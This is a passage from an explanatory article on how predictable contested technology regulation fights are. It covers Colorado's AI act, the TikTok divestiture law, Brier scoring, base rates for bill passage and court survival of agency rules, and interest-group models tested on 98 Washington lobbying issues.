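# How predictable are the outcomes of contested technology regulation fights

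## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

Governments regulate technologies through statutes, agency rules and court rulings. A contested fight is a dispute in which organised sides, such as companies, campaign groups or politicians, want different outcomes for a law or rule on a technology. Seed companies and environmental groups have fought over genetically modified crops, film studios and websites over online piracy, and AI developers and state legislators over the safety of AI systems. An early prediction of the result can help a company decide whether to hire compliance staff, or help a small campaign group choose which bill to assign its only lobbyist to.

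People commonly predict that the sides in a regulation fight will meet in the middle or that the stronger lobby will win. Predicting that nothing will change is also a forecast, though it can sound like a refusal to answer. Testing any of these predictions requires first deciding what counts as the outcome and how to measure error.

### Four meanings of "outcome"

"Will Colorado regulate AI?" combines four questions: whether the state adopts a measure, by what date, with what content, and whether the measure then survives in court and officials enforce it. A forecaster can easily be right on one of these and wrong on another.

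Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. From 1 February 2026, developers of "high-risk" AI systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (Plural Policy, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A prediction that the bill would become law would have been right, but a prediction that this duty would start on schedule would have been wrong, because in 2025 the legislature moved the start date to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems*, 2025). Before that date arrived, a federal court blocked enforcement with a temporary restraining order on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and on 14 May Polis signed a replacement whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from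 DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the 2024 act as "never implemented".

The content changed as well. The 2024 act required risk assessments and reasonable steps against discrimination, and News From The States reported that the rewrite dropped the act's broad references to "algorithmic discrimination". The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), centres on technical documentation, notices to consumers and a right to ask for human review of an adverse decision. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, so the final vote is a poor guide to how hard a fight was. The prediction that Colorado would have an AI law held true throughout, but the more specific prediction that the law would require companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination from February 2026 turned out to be false.

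A forecaster could have correctly predicted the vote and the court ruling on the US TikTok law and still been wrong to conclude that Americans would lose the app. Congress voted in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law 9 to 0 on 17 January 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The app went offline for several hours at the deadline. Donald Trump then signed an order on his first day in office to keep it running (Fortune, 2026), and a series of further orders postponed enforcement (Axios, *Scoop*, 2025). The sale to a joint venture under American control closed in January 2026, a year after the legal deadline (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026).

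Polymarket is a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Its customers bet almost $120 million on whether the United States would ban TikTok before May 2025. Under the market's rules, which the data site Struct reproduces, a ban "must have gone into effect". Holders of a crypto token called UMA, who vote on disputed bets, settled the question as "yes", reasoning that a law in force is a ban even if nobody enforces it. DL News' *Polymarket bettors rebel over prediction market's call on TikTok closure in US* reports the losing bettors' objection that TikTok had shut itself down and the government had done nothing. A follow-up market listed on Struct had tighter wording, covering whether a ban would become "legally enforceable".

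### The guesses in their plain form

The split-the-difference rule predicts that the outcome will fall midway between the sides' opening positions. It has some support from ordinary haggling. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) uses offer-by-offer records from seven settings, including used cars, injury claims, rickshaw rides and international tariff talks. In all seven, bargainers favoured offers halfway between the two latest offers, such as $180 after a seller asked for $200 and a buyer offered $160. The other side was also more likely to accept a halfway offer than one slightly more generous to them.

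Applying this pattern to politics requires two assumptions. The first is that it holds for opening positions, which are all a forecaster has at the start of a fight. The pattern concerns the two latest offers. Splits between earlier offers were less common, and opening positions are easy to inflate. *Let's Make a Deal*, a guide from the law firm Bricker Graydon, calls the evidence for a midpoint rule mixed, and the version it quotes starts from the first "semi-reasonable" offer and counteroffer, so someone must judge what was reasonable. The second assumption is that the parties will reach a deal. Of the 21,734 used-car negotiations that Keniston and colleagues examined, all at least three offers long, 59% ended in agreement. In the rest the seller kept the car, which a midpoint rule could not have predicted. Political scientists have a refined version of the rule, the compromise model, which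 averages the actors' positions, weighting each by the actor's power and by its salience, meaning how much the actor cares about the issue.

The rival prediction is that the side with more money, members and access gets its way. Interest-group models make this precise by predicting policy from the resources, organisation and stakes of the groups that lobby over it. The simple version works as a prediction only if the forecaster measures strength before the result is known, because whoever won will look strong afterwards. The forecaster also needs a baseline for judging who won. News From The States reported that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce played a part in the run-up to the 2026 rewrite of the state's 2024 act. The rewrite gave businesses narrower duties, but the attorney general can enforce it. It looks like a victory for business compared with the 2024 act, but a defeat compared with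 having no act at all.

The status quo is the policy in force before the fight, which continues if nothing is agreed. It can include regulation. In 2025 Colorado's AI act was already law and had a start date, so the stricter rule would have taken effect if legislators had done nothing. In January 2025 the default for TikTok was a ban. A forecaster who bets on "nothing changes" therefore has to work out first what happens if no one acts.

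How confident a forecaster should be in an outcome depends on the base rate, which is how often that outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Those cases form the reference class. Choosing them is hard, and no formula determines which to include. A bill to license AI developers could be compared with all bills introduced in its legislature, with those a committee has approved, or with those a rich industry opposed, and each class will give a different rate. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely, but it may contain so few cases that one unusual result changes the rate considerably.

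### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so forecasts are scored, usually with a measure that comes from weather forecasting. Brier introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), wanting a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. In its common form, the Brier score of one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2. The ones below are halved to match modern usage.

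For one bill, three forecasts score as follows.

| Stated chance that the bill passes | Score if it passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Moving from 50% to 90% improves the score by 0.24 if the bill passes and worsens it by 0.56 if the bill fails. Boldness pays only for a forecaster who has grounds for it. The algebra is short. If the true chance is q, the expected score for stating p is

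q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is due to chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, states the same result. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper", and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that forecasters do best under such a score by reporting what they believe. For a bill with a true 10% chance of passing, a forecast of 10% receives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 0% and 0.73 for a forecast of 90%.

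A forecaster's score is best compared with the score they would get by always predicting the base rate. People often treat 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything, as the mark of no skill, but it is a poor benchmark for legislation, where one outcome may be far more common than the other. If one bill in twenty passes, someone who knows only that fact and says 5% every time will score 0.0475. A score of 0.05 on those bills would be no achievement, although it would be astonishing on a run of close elections. Brier made the same point with ten rain forecasts. It rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.095, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 and saying "no rain" every time would have scored 0.30.

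A score on a single event is weak evidence of forecasting skill. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. Three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, while PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. The models had given Trump 50 to 51% on average, so they would have scored about 0.25 whoever won. The paper treats the models as that year's outliers because the markets agreed with one another. That may be right, but one election is not enough to distinguish better judgement from a lean that happened to be right.

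An ambiguous question also makes the score ambiguous. Days before the TikTok deadline, crypto.news' *Prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi expect 79-89% chance of US TikTok ban* gave Polymarket's price as 79%. The token holders resolved the question as "yes", so that forecast scores 0.04. If they had agreed with the losing side and chosen "no", it would have scored 0.62.

Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and rain followed only half of those that gave it 80% or more, which shows overconfidence. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose ten bills in a hundred pass. One forecaster says 10% for every bill and scores 0.09. Another says 50% for twenty bills, ten of which pass, and 0% for the other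 eighty, all of which fail, and scores 0.05. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates bills with a chance of passing from those with none. More generally, *Proper Calibeating* (2026) expresses the Brier score as the sum of a calibration score and a "refinement" score, which measures how well the forecaster has sorted the cases.

### Scoring a number

The natural way to score a forecast of a quantity, such as a fine, threshold or start date, is by its distance from the result. Mean absolute error is the average of those distances, measured here on a scale from 0 to 100 with the most extreme positions at the two ends. For example, Colorado's act as signed had a start date of 1 February 2026, which is 0 on the scale. A rival House bill, on the Colorado General Assembly website, would have delayed the start by eighteen months to 1 August 2027, which is 100. The legislature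 chose a five-month delay in 2025, which is 28, and the 2026 replacement set a date eleven months after the original, which is 61.

| Guess | Position | Miss against 30 June 2026 | Miss against 1 January 2027 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 28 | 61 | 44 |
| Midway, 1 November 2026 | 50 | 22 | 11 | 17 |
| The House bill's date | 100 | 72 | 39 | 56 |

The midpoint predicts best, but that result is fragile. The later date comes with a narrower law, so it is more than a postponement, and scoring the outcome in 2025 would have given the midpoint only a slight edge over "nothing changes". The result depends even more on the ends of the scale, because anyone who can add an extreme demand can move the midpoint. If another legislator had asked for a three-year delay, the same five-month delay would fall at 14 on the scale. The midpoint would then miss by 36 points and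 "nothing changes" by 14.

### Why these six fights

The test cases are six fights. The United States and Europe reached opposite results on genetically modified crops. Congress dropped the online piracy bills of 2011 and 2012 after widespread protest. US regulators have more than once adopted and then lost rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The European Union passed its AI Act and then delayed parts of it. California's governor vetoed one bill on the most advanced AI models and signed a later one. The sixth fight is the attempt to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law.

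The fights qualify because the sides fought hard, documents from the time show what each side wanted, and the results differ. A set of six industry defeats would give a perfect score to any rule that always predicts industry will lose. The fights also come from both sides of the Atlantic, because a rule that is meant to hold in general should work on both. Most of the results are now well known, so a fair test has to take each side's position and resources from records made before the result.

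The six cases cannot supply a base rate. They are famous partly because they went far, and they leave out the bills that died in committee without press coverage. Even if half of the six had ended in a new law, we could not infer the chance that the next technology bill passes. Estimating that chance requires a count that includes the forgotten cases, such as every bill introduced in a session of Congress.

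## How often bills become law and rules survive in court

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, scanned the official status records of 82,967 bills from the US Congresses that have met since January 2015. They found 558 bills about AI, of which 14 had become law, a base rate of 2.5%. A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies and has to be reintroduced, but the current Congress had not finished at the time of the count, so a few more of the 558 may still pass.

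### What counts as a bill and what counts as a law

Congress passed about 5% of bills of all kinds between 1999 and 2011, according to POPVOX (2011), a site for following legislation. In the 118th Congress (2023 to early 2025), the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills and the House produced fewer than one law for every two members, according to Volden and Wiseman (2025) in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*. These figures imply that the rate has fallen to roughly 2%.

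Some of the bills in the denominator never had a chance of becoming law. On 29 March 2023, Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, introduced 521 funding bills, none of which went any further. Volden and Wiseman count them as a single bill, but a raw count includes all 521. They make up almost 5% of the 10,762 bills in Howerter's *2023 congressional recap* (2024).

The number of bills counted as successes also varies by source. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, counted 274 successes among 11,815 bills in 2025, a rate of 2.3%, and noted that a large share were ceremonial items such as commendations. *Scalise's End of Year Recap*, from the office of the House majority leader, gives 61 bills signed into law that year, which is 0.5% of Rogers' total.

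Counts of laws also miss bills that pass inside other bills. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress, and none became law on its own. Yet Volden and Wiseman found that Congress had copied substantial parts of 11 of them into larger laws, several into the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat in the minority party, also had no bills enacted on their own, but ten were absorbed in this way. A forecast that a policy will not become law is therefore much more likely to be wrong than a forecast that a particular bill will not pass. Republican senators used the same route in 2025 when they tried to halt state AI laws through a budget package.

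A passage rate measured halfway through a Congress will be far too low, and a bill that has not moved for a year can still pass. Howerter's figures, from the tracking site GovTrack, show 34 laws by the end of 2023, the first year of the 2023–24 Congress. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip* gives a final total of 274. The same article put the next Congress on course for a record low, with 97 laws some months before the November 2026 elections. But that Congress had 61 laws after its first year, compared with its predecessor's 34, so the comparison is weaker than the headline suggests.

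### A bill's chances at each stage

If a member of Congress introduced a bill to license AI developers, a forecaster with no other information would start with a 2.5% chance of it becoming law. Whether the sponsor is in the majority party might shift that estimate a little, because House majority members averaged 1.44 on Volden and Wiseman's effectiveness score and minority members averaged 0.55.

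Time magazine reported in 2014 that committees approve about 9.4% of bills on average. If every law had to clear a committee first, a 2.5% enactment rate would give an approved bill a 27% chance of becoming law (2.5 ÷ 9.4). Some laws skip the committee stage, so the true chance is lower for any given pair of rates. The two rates also come from different periods. With the 5% enactment rate of the 2000s, the same calculation gives 53%. In either case, committee approval can multiply a bill's chance of becoming law by at most about eleven.

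Volden and Wiseman tracked the bills of eleven prominent lawmakers through every stage of Congress. These lawmakers introduced 694 bills, of which 93 passed the sponsor's own chamber and 35 became law. So 38% of the bills that passed one chamber became law, or 34% excluding those of Gary Peters, a Michigan senator who sponsored 15 of the 35 laws. They chose these lawmakers largely because they were successful, so ordinary sponsors probably do worse.

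If the Senate agrees, the last obstacle is a presidential veto. Howerter lists nine vetoes alongside the 34 laws of 2023, when a Democratic president faced a Republican House. A president whose own party runs Congress would have less to veto.

| Where the bill stands | Chance of becoming law | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2.5% | 14 of 558 AI bills |
| Approved by a committee | up to 27% | 2.5% divided by 9.4% |
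| Passed by one chamber | about 38% | 35 of 93 bills from eleven lawmakers |
| Passed by both chambers | about 79% | 34 laws and 9 vetoes in 2023 |

The third figure overstates the chances of a licensing bill that AI companies oppose, because many of the bills that cross from one chamber to the other are uncontroversial, such as those that name post offices. Contested bills usually need 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate.

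### Why "it will not pass" is such an easy forecast

Anyone who predicts that an AI bill in Congress will fail is right about 39 times in 40, but high accuracy across all bills can hide poor forecasts of the contested ones. Suppose organised sides seriously fight over 50 of every 1,000 bills, and 15 of those 50 pass, along with 10 of the other 950. The overall pass rate is then 2.5%. A forecaster who gives every bill a 2.5% chance gets a Brier score of 0.024 on the whole set, where lower is better. On the 50 contested bills, the same forecasts score 0.286, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A forecaster who knew that 30% of contested bills pass, and gave each one that chance, would score 0.21.

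The share of contested bills that pass is hard to determine because nobody labels a bill "seriously fought" when it is introduced. Committee approval is a rough substitute for that label. A better method is to track the issues lobbyists work on, instead of bills, and count how often policy changes.

### State legislatures

States pass a much larger share of their AI bills than Congress does. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from the lobbying and bill-tracking firm MultiState, reports fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023 and over 600 in 2024. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, cites MultiState's count for 2025. For 2026, the number of bills comes from one tracker, Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), written for startups, and the number of laws from another, Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

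| Year | State AI bills | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 600 | nearly 100 | about 16% |
| 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |
| 2026, laws to 1 July | over 1,500 | 109 | about 7% |

The 2026 figures in the last row will rise. Brennen's centre at New York University counted 121 AI laws by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. If another 38 pass in the second half of 2026, the total will be about 147 and the share near 10%. The centre's 159 laws for 2025 also exceed MultiState's 136, so the rate can differ by a point or two depending on the tracker. The number of laws has been steadier since 2025 than the share, because legislators keep introducing more bills. In early 2026, the 2025 total would therefore have been a better starting point than the 2025 rate for predicting how many state AI laws the year would bring.

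A single national rate also hides how much legislatures differ. Brown Political Review's *Need for Speed* reports that Massachusetts had enacted 21 of 10,508 bills, or 0.2%, by August of one year. Most states run two-year sessions, so a bill that stalls in the first year can often come back in the second.

The wording of the question makes an even larger difference. State legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026, and 14 became law, a rate of less than 14%. If 100 bills each had an independent 12% chance of passing, the chance that all of them would fail would be less than 1 in 100,000. Bills in different states are not independent, because legislators copy one another and respond to the same news, but it was still safe to forecast that at least one state would pass a chatbot law, though not that a particular bill would pass.

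Governors sign most bills that reach them, and most failed bills die long before that, so vetoes barely affect the overall rate at which bills become law. Vetoes matter much more in contested fights. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a prominent bill on advanced AI models, in 2024. Two legislatures passed moratoriums on new data centres in 2026. Maine's governor vetoed one, and New York's governor had yet to sign or veto the other in July. For a bill with determined opponents, a forecaster should estimate the chance of a signature separately, based on the governor's record and public statements.

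### European proposals

In the European Union, by contrast, the safe forecast is that a proposed law will pass. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all laws. Under the ordinary procedure, the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both agree. A dataset built with the scRapEU tool covers 2,673 ordinary procedures that began between 1992 and June 2024. Of the 2,499 that had ended, 2,259 (90%) were completed, the Commission or its partners withdrew 235, and 5 were rejected.

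One reason for the gap with Congress is who can introduce a bill. Any of the 535 members of Congress can introduce one to please constituents or make a point, while the Commission rarely drafts a law that it expects governments to refuse. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal that runs into trouble, so outright rejections are rare.

Adoption takes time, so a snapshot can understate the eventual adoption rate, as it does in Congress. By the end of March 2022, 135 of the 288 proposals the Commission had made since the 2019 elections (47%) had become law, according to Agence Europe's *More than 200 legislative proposals are expected by May 2024* (2022). Of the 153 still in negotiation, only 29 were blocked or making difficult progress. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) puts the average time to completion in the 2019 to 2024 term at 17 months for laws agreed at first reading,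 the earliest stage at which Parliament and Council can settle, and 39 months for those that needed a second reading. A Commission proposal with a 90% chance of adoption would therefore have a much smaller chance of adoption within a year. The 90% also doesn't measure how much of the original text survives, which is usually what the lobbying is about.

### Models that predict passage

Political scientists and computer scientists have tried to beat these base rates with software for more than a decade. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) used the wording of bills to predict which would get out of committee. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2017) predicted enactment for nearly 70,000 bills. Nay trained a model on past Congresses and tested it on the next one, repeating this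 from 2001 through the Congress that ended in early 2015.

That work compared predictions based on a bill's text with predictions based on its context, such as whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party. At introduction, context alone predicted better than text alone. With the latest version of each bill, text alone did better, and combining the two always worked best. A plausible reason for the change is that bills that advance get amended, so their later text reflects their progress. This helps forecasters who update their predictions during a fight, but not on the first day.

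Accuracy figures can mislead because nearly every bill fails. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025), a paper on climate lobbying, cites a combination of three methods that predicted passage in Congress with 80.13% accuracy from a bill's sponsor, text and timing. Predicting that every bill would fail would have been more accurate, unless the test set had a far higher share of successful bills than Congress does.

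Le and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly, so always predicting failure scores 0.50. They tested language models on 99 AI bills from several jurisdictions, of which 38 were adopted and 61 failed. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. A language model given the bill's text scored 0.80, even though the prompt included the 2.5% enactment rate. Giving the model up to eight dated events that preceded the bill raised the score to 0.89.

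The gain over the simple rule is three points, and it comes entirely from the 36% of bills for which the researchers had recorded any earlier events. Hindsight may explain some of it. In a check covering 50 policies, 229 of the events the researchers kept came from analyses published after the date of the bill, so analysts' knowledge of what happened next could have influenced which events they mentioned. A version in which eight simulated participants discussed each bill reached 0.96, but its models finished training after 64% of the bills, so the results may have been in their training data. The paper's main models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind those of late 2026, so these scores are not an upper limit. They suggest that a better model would have to gain its advantage from information about the events around a bill, because the bill's legislature already accounts for most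 of the predictive accuracy.

### Agency rules in court

Federal agencies also write technology rules under existing statutes, and opponents can ask a court to strike them down. As with bills, the survival rate depends on whether a forecaster counts every rule or only the contested ones.

Between 1996 and the end of the first Trump administration, federal agencies issued 1,872 "major" rules, a legal category that includes rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Opponents challenged 21.3% of them in court, and judges upheld 49.4% of those on which they ruled. Together, these figures suggest that roughly one major rule in nine lost in court, at least in part. Courts upheld 63.0% of the Clinton administration's challenged major rules but only 32.1% of those from Trump's first term, when opponents also sued more often. The Biden administration's rate was 40.5% in an early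 count, with many cases still open.

The rates lawyers usually quote are higher because they cover agency decisions of every size. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to classify about 500,000 published federal cases and found that since 1920 agencies have won 58% of disputes over the meaning of a statute in the courts of appeals and 50% in the Supreme Court. He also cites an earlier study by Barnett and Walker, which found a 71% win rate for agencies in the appeals courts between 2003 and 2013.

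During that decade, courts followed Chevron deference, a 1984 doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* examined 91 decisions from the following 14 months and found that agencies won 57% of the disputes over statutory meaning, down from about 70% under Chevron. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from a group that opposed Chevron, welcomes the drop as a sign that judges are doing their job again. Justice Department lawyers see less change, and one of them, in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, called agency win rates "pretty consistent".

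The disagreement is partly about the baseline. A rate of 57% is a steep fall from Barnett and Walker's 71% but ordinary compared with Stiglitz's hundred-year average. Stiglitz found no consistent link between the doctrine in force and how often agencies won. He suggests that overworked judges tend to go along with agencies in routine cases and that, when judges care about a result, any doctrine is loose enough to let them reach it. Agencies may also write bolder rules when they expect deference, which would hide some of deference's effect on win rates.

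New rules have done much worse than those averages. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reviewed cases citing the decision in its first six months. Courts fully upheld a new rule in 6 decisions and blocked, cancelled or sent one back in 31, so agencies won 16% of the time. They won 71% of cases about individual orders, such as permits and enforcement actions. The 16% is probably too low as a general rate, because several decisions could concern the same rule, some of the 31 were temporary blocks, and Craig thinks many of the rules would also have been vulnerable under the old doctrine. Still, a new technology rule that reinterprets an old statute and faces an industry ready to sue is more like the rules in Craig's count than like a disputed permit, so 40% is a more sensible starting estimate than 70% for the chance that it is upheld.

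## Interest-group models tested on 98 Washington lobbying issues

Unlike base rates for bills and agency rules, interest-group models are based on who is fighting and how hard. Economists and political scientists developed the best-known models between 1965 and 1980, and these don't all predict the same winner.

### What the models predict

The basic mechanism in interest-group models comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost five companies $10 million each and save 50 million people $2 each. The public would gain twice as much as the companies would lose. But few people will campaign for $2, and those who do nothing still save the money if the rule passes, which economists call free riding. A company with $10 million at stake will pay for a lobbyist even if the other four pay nothing. Olson therefore expected small groups with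 concentrated stakes to organise and large, scattered groups to stay quiet, unless something besides the cause, such as compulsory membership, keeps the large group together.

George Stigler, another economist, extended the argument to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Industries can offer politicians votes and money, and governments can offer industries subsidies, barriers against new competitors and control over prices. Stigler therefore expected industries to obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His model predicts the content of a rule more than its chance of passing. A costly licence for AI developers, for example, might suit the largest companies because smaller rivals could not afford it. A forecaster who uses the model has to find out what the industry wants, and its members may disagree.

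Sam Peltzman dropped the idea of a single winner in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Peltzman's regulator seeks support from two groups at once: producers, who reward high profits, and consumers, who punish high prices. Let M be political support, p the price and π(p) the industry's profit at that price. The regulator raises the price until one more small increase would gain as much support from producers as it would lose among consumers:

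(∂M/∂π) × π′(p) = −∂M/∂p

Higher prices reduce support, so the right-hand side is positive. The extra profit from a small price rise, π′(p), must also be positive. A monopolist would keep raising the price until that extra profit reached zero, so the regulated price is lower than the one the industry would choose.

Suppose a service costs $20 a unit to provide and buyers take 100 − p units at price p. Competition would bring the price down to $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. If the regulator values a dollar of benefit to buyers at two-thirds of a dollar of profit, its best price is $40, midway between the two. If it values that dollar at 50 cents, its best price is about $47, and at 90 cents, about $27. Neither side gets everything, as under the split-the-difference rule, but the midpoint is correct for only one set of political weights. Nobody can observe those weights in advance,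 although the compromise model, which has been tested separately on European Union decisions, is an attempt to estimate them.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, and neither wins for good | Entrepreneurial politics: the proposal usually fails unless a skilled champion or a scandal carries it |
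| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually get their way, often quietly | Majoritarian politics: the result depends on public opinion and party leaders |

A law that burdens a few AI developers to protect everyone else is an example of entrepreneurial politics, so Wilson's model predicts by default that it will fail unless there is a crisis. The fight between film studios and websites over piracy is closer to interest-group politics. The exceptions are hard to forecast because they are easiest to spot after a champion has succeeded.

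### Choosing the 98 issues

Testing such models requires a set of fights that were not chosen for their drama. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, built one from the reports that American lobbying organisations must file. They drew organisations at random, with the most active the most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist on the staff of each to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, even if it was only the subject of the latest phone call.

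The issues ranged from permanent normal trade relations with China to what Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, pays clinical social workers who see patients in nursing facilities. Some had never become bills. The team interviewed 315 people between 1999 and 2002, during the last two years of Bill Clinton's presidency and the first two of George W. Bush's. They followed each issue for four years, through the Congress in which they first heard of it and the next one.

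They then divided the participants into sides, each made up of everyone who wanted the same policy result, whether or not they worked together. The 98 issues had 214 sides, of which 130 wanted change and 84 defended the status quo. Sixty issues had two sides, 16 had one and 22 had three or more. About 40% of the 2,221 advocates on these sides were government officials. The team counted officials as participants because very few of the officials involved were neutral.

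The sample leans towards Congress. Lawyers and engineers who deal with agencies often do not register as lobbyists, so the method may miss disputes that stay entirely within an agency or a court. This is a serious gap for technology rules, because agencies write much of their content. A Cato Institute review of the book suggests that agency disputes may attract fewer opponents, which would give powerful groups more influence there.

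### How the issues ended

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had changed on 40 of the 98 issues (41%) after four years, whereas only 2.5% of AI bills in Congress become law. The rate for issues is higher partly because several bills can address one issue, and an agency or a president can settle it without a bill. For example, Congress dropped a provision on generic AIDS drugs for Africa from a trade bill, but Clinton put it into force by executive order. Lobbyists also avoid hopeless causes, which raises the rate further.

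The rate is about the same when both sides are organised. Policy changed on 32 (40%) of the 80 issues that had organised interests on more than one side. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a contested federal policy will change within four years. Within two years, policy changed on 31% of all 98 issues.

These results count against the split-the-difference rule. "Modest" change meant a small change that usually gave its advocates only part of what they wanted, such as Congress's funding of 22 grants of roughly $150,000 each for infant hearing tests. Only 13 issues ended that way. On the 27 with significant change, the advocates of change tended to get most or all of what they sought. The House voted on permanent trade relations with China without considering any amendments, and the Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted amount of sulphur in petrol by 90%.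 The three categories are coarse, however, and a halfway result on a very large proposal could still count as significant.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the pattern to scarce attention. Congressional leaders have far more proposals than time, so they ignore most of them, and by the time a problem reaches the top of the list, they are usually convinced that the old policy is seriously flawed. Officials and lobbyists also watch one another. Once several prominent people back a proposal, others join because they expect it to pass, and some opponents give up and try to join the negotiations. Small early differences can therefore determine whether a policy changes greatly or not at all, which makes the pattern across many issues easier to predict than the outcome of any single issue.

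Public prominence may make policy change more likely. The team rated each issue's salience by the attention it received from the press and government. Policy changed on 21 of the 64 issues with low or moderate salience (33%) and on 19 of the 34 with high or very high salience (56%). These percentages merge categories, which can make a pattern look stronger than it is when done after seeing the data. The team kept all four salience levels and three outcomes separate in its test and found no significant relationship. It also notes that the press may pay more attention to an issue because change is already likely.

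Few of the fights were over by the end of the four years. Lobbying continued beyond the first two-year period on 87 of the 98 issues, and on 62 it had also begun before that period. Some changes did not last. For example, the Clinton administration issued broad rules on workplace injuries after the November 2000 election, and Congress revoked them soon after Bush took office. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues returned to the 98 issues to ask whether the same sides are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. Their conference abstract gives no results.

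### Did the richer side win?

For each issue, the team compared the sides' resources and checked whether the side with more of each had won. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a set of lecture slides, gives these figures:

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| High-level government allies | 78% | 23 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 63% | 35 |
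| Mid-level government allies | 60% | 48 |
| Finances of business members | 53% | 34 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 50% | 58 |
| Finances of associations | 50% | 58 |
| Number of members | 50% | 58 |

A July 2008 manuscript of the book gave figures of 45% to 56% for the same eight resources, with high-level allies lowest. The later count leaves out ties and issues without an opposing side. The money figures barely changed, but the figure for high-level allies (party leaders in Congress and the White House) rose from 45% to 78%. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner 2014) cites the published book for the 78%, so that is the better figure to use.

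Money predicted the winner about as well as chance. Allies did better, predicting the winner on 18 of 23 issues (78%), but with so small a sample the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 90%. Former officials predicted the winner on 22 of 35 issues (63%). Baumgartner marks that result as statistically significant, but chance alone would produce 22 or more correct predictions about 9% of the time.

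Having allies may be a sign of coming success as well as a cause of it. Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials have time to lead on only a few issues and choose those where a strong side has already formed. They expect any single group's resources to matter little, and heavy press coverage or partisan conflict to discourage officials. A forecaster can still use the number of allies as a signal if it is counted early enough. A late count may include officials who joined because the result was already clear.

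### The president's position

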